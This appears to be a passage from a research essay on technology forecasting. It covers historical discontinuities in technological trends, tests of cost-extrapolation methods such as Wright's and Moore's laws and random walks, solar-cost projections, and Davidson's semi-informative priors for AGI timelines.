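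The number of years by which a record beats its trend is a poor guide to how surprising the record was, because a long period of stagnation can also make that number enormous. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built. For more than four thousand years, nobody had built anything over 20% taller than the tallest pyramid, so at the past rate of progress almost any advance would have taken millennia. Grace did not count this jump as robust, but she did count the tower's 54-year jump on another trend, the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time.

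Trends that are hard to extrapolate are more likely to have discontinuities. All ten trends that looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential had at least one, compared with only about half of the twenty that looked consistently linear or consistently exponential. A real jump may have changed the shape of some of the ten. But a forecaster who has to keep changing the curve will also make larger errors, and the method counts a large enough error as a discontinuity.

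The list of ten depends on one person's judgment. Grace would not be surprised if further work changed it by one or two entries, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. Some of the judgments were close. For example, Grace lists HMS Warrior among the robust discontinuities but calls it non-robust later in the same article.

### Why 32% is a loose upper bound

A forecaster would ideally draw trends at random and count how many contain a jump. AI Impacts instead favored technologies that people had suggested as discontinuous, and then metrics on which a jump seemed likely, because it wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they arise. Its researchers describe the resulting set as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. They also needed usable data, and had not yet properly examined about fifty of the roughly ninety suggestions when they wrote up the method.

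Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had a large robust discontinuity. The true share for an arbitrary trend is probably lower, because the project looked for trends likely to have jumps. How much lower depends on how well that selection worked, and the evidence is mixed. Grace notes that many suggested cases turned out to be smooth, while jumps turned up where nobody had been looking for them. That would mean the selection did little and the true share is fairly close to 32%. But she also observes that the kind of metric most prone to jumps was the kind the project studied most, which suggests that the selection did work.

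The 32% bound could even be too low for the full lifetime of a technology, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

AI Impacts had earlier described jumps of more than ten years as rare, with about five verified examples. After the full count, Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The number rose partly because systematic calculation picks up jumps that a person looking at the graph would not notice.

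### Jumps are more common in some metrics than in others

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they track the purpose of the activity. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is good to have but far from the whole purpose. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, comes close to the purpose. AI Impacts also separated products that people use from technical quantities such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

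| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend | Share of trends with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 33% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |

Six trends for ships and tall structures account for much of the high figure for product features. The other ten product features had between about 2.4 and 3.6 discontinuities each, still well above every other group. The difference is probably real within this collection, but six performance trends are too few to say much about performance in general.

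One likely explanation is that a builder can push a single feature very far by giving up others. The makers of the Paris Gun traded accuracy and payload for range. This is harder with a metric that covers most of what users want, because the sacrifices lower the metric too. Grace asks whether metrics jump less when people work harder and more directly to improve them, but AI Impacts had not tested this. Only three metrics were meant to measure overall value, including cost. None had a discontinuity, though they were so hard to measure that the researchers could easily have missed one.

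If the pattern carries over to AI, a sudden leap on one narrow test is much less surprising than a sudden leap in the value of the work AI systems do. A forecaster who reads that "technology jumps 2.3 times per trend" should check whether the forecast is about performance on a narrow test or the value of AI systems' work.

### How two smooth trends can produce a jump

For about eighty years before the First World War, passenger liners crossed the Atlantic a little faster every few years. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump in passenger speed equaled 352 years of progress at the previous rate, and describes it as a relatively fundamental change in how people crossed.

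Aircraft had been getting faster for years while they gained the range to cross the Atlantic, so when they finally qualified for the speed record, all of that improvement showed up at once. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew crossed in several hops and took more than ten days, which was slower than a good liner.

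A simple model shows how large such a jump should be. Suppose ship speeds grow at a rate $g$ and aircraft speeds at a faster rate $h$, both exponentially. Aircraft catch up with ships in speed, but take another $w$ years to gain the range they need. By then they are faster than ships by a factor of $e^{(h-g)w}$, and the first crossing is ahead of the ship trend by

$$D = \frac{h-g}{g}\,w$$

years. If ships gain 1% a year and aircraft 9%, a wait of 16 years gives a jump of 128 years. A wait of one year gives only eight, below the ten-year threshold. Neither technology has to depart from its own trend at any point.

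With missiles, physics makes the jump even harder to avoid. Until the 1950s, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was in a piloted vehicle. A ballistic missile is different because it coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engine stops. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed $v$ travels a distance $R = v^2/a$, where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is

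$$u = \frac{v}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{aR}{2}}$$

For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. A slower missile on that path would fall into the sea. The Lockheed Constellation of 1945, the aircraft behind the previous jump in the series, flew at 288 knots, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*. The first ballistic missile to cross an ocean therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast as such aircraft. The Soviet R-7, tested in August 1957, flew at about 10,000 knots.

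The jump might not have happened if aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, or if rockets had arrived much later. But Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and would eventually be high enough for a rocket to cross an ocean. A forecaster who followed only the record for Atlantic crossings would have had no warning. Forecasters therefore benefit from following methods that are improving faster than the record holder, even if those methods are still too limited to hold the record.

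Grace suspects that rockets affected the records for altitude and land speed in a similar way, but had not checked how common the pattern is. Nuclear weapons involve a different kind of threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

### Jumps often come with a change of pace

Grace judged at a glance that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of growth. In 14 of those 15, at least one of the changes coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, but rose by 129 a year starting with the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet. The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 around the invention of the printing press.

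The link between accelerations and discontinuities is partly a product of the method, because AI Impacts generally keeps using the old rate until the third point of a faster period. Superconductors began to improve as much in one year as they previously had in 14, so a record set one year into the faster period looks 13 years early. A sharp acceleration will therefore usually count as a discontinuity, even if nothing else happened.

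The observation is still useful. Grace concludes that a discontinuity greatly raises the chance of more fast progress, but warns that she made the count quickly and that someone should check it before relying on it. There are exceptions even among the ten events, so one surprising record isn't enough to tell whether the next few will be just as surprising or progress will stop. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians more than doubled the height record within about a century, and their record then stood for nearly four thousand years. After the Great Eastern, shipbuilders took four decades to build another ship as large.

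### A survey that did not start from suspected jumps

Nuño Sempere, who also studied the Great Eastern, tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that nobody had made with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, read mostly the article on each, and judged whether it had a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called twelve of the discontinuities big, which gives 24%. They are in aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum, radar, radio, cars, transistors and a method of copying DNA. (The transistor was only a "maybe".)

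To compare this with AI Impacts' results, Sempere guessed that a thorough study would confirm a third of the twelve as large and robust. That would be four out of 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. He thought the robustness test was too strict because it excludes real jumps that have poor data. He was surprised that the fall in book prices after the printing press had not passed.

A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied with a rough check on Sempere's guess of one third. The project had studied eight of his 50 technologies, including seven of the twelve for which he had answered yes and suspected a big discontinuity. It had found large robust discontinuities in three of those seven. The same proportion of all twelve would give about five technologies, or 10% of the 50. Seven cases are too few to tell 33% from 43%, so the check supports only the rough size of Sempere's estimate.

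The same reply raised a problem with counting technologies. Broad fields have more chances to contain a jump, since "robotics" covers hundreds of things one could measure and "condoms" very few. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad fields and 24% of the narrow ones. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad fields, at 29% against 10%.

Sempere did not choose a metric for each technology, so it is not always clear what jumped. A critic later objected that the boom in petroleum after 1850 was a jump in how much people used. Use can jump whenever a better product replaces a worse one, even if the product itself improved gradually. Another reader doubted that the transistor was a jump, because the cost of computation kept falling at nearly the same rate when the most important type of transistor appeared in 1959.

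The most useful objection for AI concerns timing. In *All of NunoSempere's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Sempere contrasts his result of 24% with the 5% estimate that others had been using for AI. A critic accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history. But the AI estimate was for a jump when systems first reach roughly human-level intelligence, and a 24% chance over the whole history is compatible with 5% for that one stretch. The critic also expected fewer jumps in a field where many people had been working hard for sixty years, because they would already have found the easy improvements.

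Another reader rejected the whole exercise, arguing that almost any development can be made to look continuous with enough archival research and hindsight, and that what matters is whether it looked continuous to the people who had to respond. For Tokugawa Japan, for example, large ships did not arrive gradually. Sempere answered that he had not smoothed over abrupt changes. Radar improved in many small steps during the Second World War, but so fast that German submarines lost much of their effectiveness, and he had counted it as a discontinuity. His looser standard does capture this kind of abrupt change, but it depends on his own impressions.

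### One record, several probabilities

To turn the historical record into a forecast, one needs a rate $p$ and a number of chances $n$. If the chances are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of at least one jump is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to four rates for large robust discontinuities, three of them from AI Impacts and one from Sempere.

| Rate | Period or number of chances | Probability of a jump |
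|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, averaging the trends' own rates | 20 years | 2% |
| 0.02% a year, pooling the years of all trends | 20 years | 0.4% |
| 1.4% per new data point | 17 new records | 21% |
| 1% a year, in the 10% of technologies that ever jump (Sempere) | 20 years | 2% |

The two yearly rates from AI Impacts differ because some trends are very long. One rate is an average over trends, so a short record of particle accelerators counts as much as a long record of tall structures. The other pools the years from all the trends, so the long records dominate, and they contain thousands of years of poor data in which nobody could have detected a jump.

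Sempere's rate of roughly 1% a year agrees with the average, but this is weak confirmation because the rate depends heavily on which technologies are included and when counting starts. He counted from when each technology began, or from 1750 if it was older, and found that big discontinuities came after 88 years on average. He left out printing, whose jump came in 1450. Including printing and counting every technology from its beginning raises the average to 1,055 years and makes the rate ten times lower.

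A simpler explanation for the gap between 2% and 21% is that AI sets records more often than most technologies. A rate of 0.1% a year is equivalent to 1.4% per record if a typical trend sets a record about every 14 years, but seventeen AI records in twenty years is nearly one a year. Using the yearly rate therefore assumes that AI advances at the pace of bridges and buildings, which is too slow. Using the rate per record errs in the other direction. Frequent records are usually small steps, but this method gives each one the same chance of being a jump of a century's progress as a new longest bridge. If some AI test had a new record every month, the formula would give an absurd 97% chance of a large jump within twenty years.

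The share of progress that came from large jumps is a better figure for the question that most concerns AI forecasters. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Grace reads this as the chance that technology reaches a given level of progress in a large jump. If that level is human performance on some task, the figure bears directly on the objection about timing, and using it doesn't require a guess about how many years or records remain. It is still an upper bound because of how the researchers chose the trends. It also averages over very different cases: most trends had no large robust jump, and in those that had one, such jumps made up 38% of the progress.

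All of these rates are hard to apply to a fast-moving technology, because they measure jumps in years of past progress. For warships growing by 0.43% a year, a hundred-year jump is an increase of 54%. For a metric that doubles every year, it is a factor of about $10^{30}$, and even the ten-year minimum for a discontinuity is a factor of a thousand. AI could improve tenfold overnight on such a metric and be only about three years ahead of its trend. By this definition AI will hardly ever have a large discontinuity, but three years of progress in one night could still leave governments and companies unprepared. AI Impacts did not count jumps that small. Grace lists the distribution of smaller jumps as a question for later research, and for a technology as fast as AI that distribution would be more useful than the count of hundred-year jumps.

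## How accurately do technology trends predict later progress?

AI Impacts looked for progress at least ten years ahead of its trend. A forecaster also needs to know how large ordinary errors are, in both directions. To measure them, researchers hide the later part of a record, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with what happened. The largest tests use the costs of fifty to sixty products. They show that simple extrapolation works fairly well for technologies that are already getting cheaper, and that for solar power it did much better than official projections. But errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead, and few of the tests measure performance rather than cost.

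### Progress with time or with production

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the cost of a technology. The data covered 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other fields. For each technology, they included the inflation-adjusted unit cost and the amount produced every year for 10 to 39 years.

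The two best-known formulas are Moore's law and Wright's law. Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalized version, the cost $c$ of any technology falls by a constant percentage a year:

$$c(t) = c_0 e^{-at}$$

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, for aircraft, that cost depends on cumulative production $x$, the total number of units ever made:

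$$c = b\,x^{-w}$$

Every doubling of $x$ then cuts the cost by the same percentage. People usually explain this as learning by doing. The difference between the two laws matters for policy because building more of something makes it cheaper sooner under Wright's law, while under Moore's law costs fall at the same rate over time no matter how much anyone builds.

Of the other four formulas, one uses only annual production, to capture economies of scale. Another combines annual and cumulative production, a third combines cumulative production and time, and the last is Wright's law with a one-year delay.

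The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast the cost in every later year on record, and repeated this for each starting year. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the actual cost, so forecasting twice the actual cost is as large an error as forecasting half of it.

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it. This is typical of formulas with too much freedom to match past data. The remaining formulas differed little. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so whether a technology is erratic matters more to a forecaster than which law to use.

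For a typical technology, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecast. In the same study, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five. These are average errors, so a miss of more than a factor of two in 2020 would not have been very surprising.

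The near tie between the two laws has a simple explanation, which D. Sahal suggested in 1979. Suppose that costs follow Moore's law and that cumulative production grows exponentially, as $x = x_0 e^{gt}$. Solving for $t$ and substituting it into Moore's law gives

$$c = c_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a/g}$$

which is Wright's law with $w = a/g$. With $a = 0.10$ and $g = 0.35$, roughly the rates for solar power, production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 18%.

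Production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all of the 62 cases. Its growth rarely sped up or slowed down enough to tell the two laws apart, so the data cannot show whether making more units causes costs to fall. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

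### Why forecasts get worse with distance

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to all the past data and extended it. They therefore predicted that costs would return to the line after a temporary rise. Solar prices had risen above their line in the years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive, so the solar forecast had a sharp drop in its first year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest cost instead and treat every deviation as permanent. They found that this gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Their model is a random walk with drift:

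$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

Here $y$ is the natural logarithm of the cost, $\mu$ (the drift) is the average yearly change in $y$, and $n$ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation $K$.

Suppose a forecaster has the last $m$ yearly changes and wants to predict the cost $h$ years ahead. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of those changes, $\hat\mu$, and predicts $y_t + h\hat\mu$. The true value will be $y_t + h\mu$ plus the next $h$ shocks. Subtracting the prediction from the true value leaves

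$$\text{error} = h(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+h})$$

The first part of the error comes from misjudging the drift. An average of $m$ independent changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by $h$ multiplies the variance by $h^2$. The second part comes from future shocks, whose variances add up to $K^2h$. Past shocks determine the first part and future shocks the second, so the two are independent and their variances add:

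$$\text{variance} = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The two terms are equal when $h = m$. When the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back ($h > m$), a wrong estimate of the trend adds more to the expected error than future surprises do. This is usually the case when someone extends ten years of AI data by twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies that had become cheaper. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that shocks persist, so unusually fast progress in one year tends to continue into the next. When Farmer and Lafond corrected the formula for this, it matched the errors well.

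Their figures for solar modules, the panels without installation, show how the uncertainty widens. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 a year and a $K$ of 0.15. The ranges below cover two standard deviations on each side, or about 95% of the probability.

| Years ahead | Median forecast | Range, simple formula | Range, corrected for persistent shocks |
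|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.24 to $1.02 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.89 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.03 to $0.69 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

After 17 years, the top of the corrected range is about 60 times the bottom, but the forecast is still informative because most of the range lies below the starting price. Farmer and Lafond estimate a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The simple formula ignores the persistence of shocks and gives about 1%, so a forecaster using it would be far too confident that prices would fall.

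Forecasts improved with longer records, and errors fell steadily as the researchers increased the number of past changes from 4 to 16, which would be expected if each technology improves at a fairly constant rate. But for the warships, an average rate going back to 1637 badly understated later growth. Most of the cost records cover only a few decades, though, and Nagy and colleagues point out that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over longer periods.

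The formula also implies that some of AI Impacts' smaller discontinuities are probably noise. AI Impacts calculates past growth rates from the first and last points, which gives the same result as averaging the yearly changes because the values in between cancel out. For a technology like solar modules, the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast is five to seven years of normal progress. A figure that arrived after a ten-year gap would therefore be ten or more years ahead of trend 3% to 8% of the time through noise alone. The comparison is inexact because records, unlike costs, can't get worse.

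Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility $K$ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. They knew of no reason to expect this, but suggested that faster progress might amplify fluctuations. With ten years of data and the simple formula, the typical error in a forecast ten years ahead is about 30% for a technology whose costs fall by 5% a year, and a factor of six for one whose costs fall by 39% a year.

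The fast technology is no harder to predict, however, when the error is measured in years. A factor of six is less than four years of progress for the fast technology, while 30% is about five years of progress for the slow one. A forecast for a fast-moving technology can therefore be badly wrong about the level in a given year but off by only a few years about when the technology reaches a given level.

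### Solar power and the official projections

Many energy planners relied on large economic models instead of trend lines. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 projections from nine modeling teams with the actual cost of building solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. On average the teams projected that costs would fall 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, which amounts to about 80% over ten years, compared with 23% under the average projection.

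The International Energy Agency also overestimated the future cost of solar electricity, even in scenarios that assumed strong climate policy and rapid innovation. Modelers call such figures projections because they describe what would happen under certain assumptions. Errors in them still matter because the figures inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and guide climate policy.

Many of these models already contained Wright's law. Their builders added limits, such as a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum speed at which countries could install it, because a model in which building more panels makes them cheaper, and cheaper panels lead to more building, can predict that the whole world will switch to solar implausibly fast. But real costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supports having them. Growth does eventually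 slow, as a logistic curve assumes, but the modelers guessed the ceiling so badly that leaving it out would have given better forecasts.

Trend extrapolation was more accurate, although it was also pessimistic. Solar costs had been falling by about 10% a year over the long run. If they had kept falling at that rate from 2010, they would have been about 1.8 times their actual level in 2020. The average projection was nearly four times the actual level. An error of 1.8 times over ten years is within the normal range for Farmer and Lafond's method.

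Other energy forecasts erred in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of expert judgments with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred. These results are not enough to conclude that extrapolation usually underestimates progress, because in Farmer and Lafond's broader set of technologies, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than predicted.

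Way and colleagues also tested their own method, a version of Wright's law with error ranges, on past data for four energy technologies. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the record was short and erratic, but the ranges were wide enough to reflect this. These tests were easier than real forecasting, partly because Wright's law needs a figure for future production. The researchers used the amounts that were actually installed later, which a planner in 2010 would have had to guess.

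Production is probably harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would rise from 0.22% of the world's energy to 20% by 2027 if it kept growing at 42.5% a year, its average from 1983 to 2013, while world energy use grew at 2.6%. Five years later, at the same rates, solar would exceed the world's total energy use. They offered the calculation only to show that solar could become important quickly, and noted that a forecast of nuclear power made the same way in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

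### Forecasts of events

Cost forecasts are convenient to test because someone measures costs every year. Many forecasts about AI instead concern an event, such as the arrival of a machine that can do a certain job. Evidence on the accuracy of event forecasts comes from reviews that collect old predictions and check which came true.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts had the highest share of predictions that eventually came true, but quantitative methods predicted the timing more accurately. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event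 too early as too late.

On this evidence, it would make sense to ask experts what AI will eventually be able to do and use trends to estimate when. However, the finding may be confounded because forecasters were not randomly assigned to methods. People may use quantitative methods mainly where good data already make the future easier to predict.

Carie Mullins and her team did a larger, related study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess. But the team could not build a model that used a forecast's features to predict whether it would be accurate. Much of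 the accuracy seemed to depend on chance, or on things the team had not recorded.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) doubts that anyone can learn much from such reviews. He examined them for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and paid for a follow-up study of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. He was not convinced by the random guesses the reviews used as a baseline. A random guess about whether a president will still be in office on a certain date has a 50% chance of being right, but there is no such obvious figure for the chance that some invention will exist by 2000. Without a sound baseline, a good score may just mean that the forecasters chose easy questions.

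Many old predictions are also too vague to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That phrase might cover a computer that beats people at chess, or it might require something much more general. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, either. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one at 90%.

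In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a famous list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct.

Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not show why. New Space Economy suggests that computing has longer records of measurements than technologies whose spread depends on regulation or public funding. If this explains the difference, forecasts should be more accurate for the parts of AI that people measure well, such as the price of computation, than for the parts they measure poorly.

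*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of predicting breakthroughs. The magazine probably put too much weight on new science. The paper similarly suggests that forecasters might do better to watch components that have improved rapidly for decades, such as integrated circuits, and ask what those will soon make affordable. A forecaster could have used the same method before 1957 by following rocket speeds.

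### Survivors, units and consequences

The cost data overrepresent technologies that lasted. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of figures without a gap, which excludes a product that fails after three years. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They used the full records to decide, so a forecaster at an earlier date would not have known which technologies to leave out. US forecasters did not foresee nuclear power's lack of improvement, and for decades they underestimated its cost by a factor of about three.

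According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies do not get cheaper at all after adjusting for inflation. The tests therefore suggest that a technology's past rate of improvement is a good guide to its future rate if the technology is among the minority that keep improving. AI has been improving quickly, but the tests cannot show whether it will remain in that minority.

Unit cost is also a narrow measure of progress. Televisions improved greatly in quality, which the price per television does not capture, and a modern transistor performs very differently from an early one. Direct tests of performance forecasts are scarcer. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes one in which researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual figures fell within the predicted ranges, but four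 years is a short test for a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

Even an accurate forecast of a metric may be little help in predicting its effects. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, or roughly a hundred-millionfold over the 38 years on record. Someone who extrapolated that trend from the early years could have predicted the price correctly without foreseeing search engines or smartphones. Forecasts of solar module prices have the same limitation on a smaller scale, because the cost of relying on solar power also depends on installation, interest rates and storage.

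In another of Muehlhauser's examples, forecasters predicted in 1964 that a central store of data with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Access to what became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Similarly, forecasters can't get a date for AGI from a trend in AI time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete) until they decide what length counts as AGI.

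## How have past trends been turned into dates for advanced AI?

Forecasters have estimated dates for advanced AI from three main kinds of historical record: how long ambitious research goals usually take, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how the world economy has grown over thousands of years. Around 2020, three researchers at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy each used one of these records. They estimated, respectively, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, and a 50% chance that the world economy would be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Each figure depends heavily on inputs that the historical data don't determine. The economic forecast also has a precedent from 1960, when researchers fitted a similar curve to world population that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

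### Years of research as failed attempts

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but learns nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI by 2036. His definition of AGI also requires the system to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

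He treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success in the next trial at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ trials without a success. After 64 years of research without AGI, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the period between 2020 and 2036.

The trouble is where the rule starts. Before the first trial it gives a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the figure rises to 99%. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability $p$, which expresses how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried. After $n$ failed years, the chance for the next year is

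$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}$$

The forecaster reasons as if there had already been $1/p$ trials with one success. After $n$ more failures, there is one success in $1/p + n$ trials. In Davidson's example, a traveler who puts the chance of rain at 1 in 50 and then sees ten dry days should lower it to 1 in 60. Another input controls how quickly failures change the forecaster's mind. The formula above uses Davidson's preferred value, and other values he finds reasonable make little difference.

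To find the chance of success within $k$ years, one multiplies the chances of failure in each year and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$P = \frac{k}{1/p + n + k - 1}$$

With $p = 1/300$, $n = 64$ and $k = 16$, this gives 4.2%, the figure Davidson reports. The table also shows the same calculation for 2026, after 70 failed years.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2026 |
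|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |

The forecasts fall almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. With $p = 1/300$, the chance for a single year fell only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The only change to the formula's inputs over those six years was six more failures, so it doesn't account for the enormous improvement in AI systems during that time.

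### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson uses four historical reference classes to set $p$. The one he considers most relevant is ambitious technologies that a scientific field has explicitly tried to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, they suggest a $p$ as high as 1/50, but the list leaves out failed attempts. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first century.

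Two other classes give upper limits on $p$. Davidson counts about ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. A $p$ above roughly 1/100 for each would imply more breakthroughs per decade than he thinks realistic. He also assumes that history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a $p$ below 1/130. The last class is famous mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

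He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He thinks others could reasonably differ from his individual estimates by a factor of three or more. The data rule out some extreme values, but he uses judgment to choose a number within the range.

The choice of starting date matters less when years are weighted by population, economic growth or technical progress. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally as a failed trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 0.2%. Davidson's weightings bring it back up to about 3%, because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. AI Impacts' yearly rates of discontinuity have the same problem of counting ancient and modern years equally.

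Redefining a trial changes the forecast more. In another version, Davidson counts each 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He estimates that AI research has grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole since 1930. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years, and the central forecast for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If a trial is instead a 1% rise in the computation used in the largest training run, the forecast rises to 15%. His overall figure of 8% is a weighted average of these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. Other choices he finds plausible give figures from 1% to 18%.

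The version based on computation was probably too cautious. In the slower of Davidson's two scenarios, computation becomes a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and spending on the largest run rises from $4.6 million to $100 million. Together, these changes multiply the computation used in the largest run by about 2,200. That increase would take less than six years at the fourfold annual growth given in DeepMind's safety plan.

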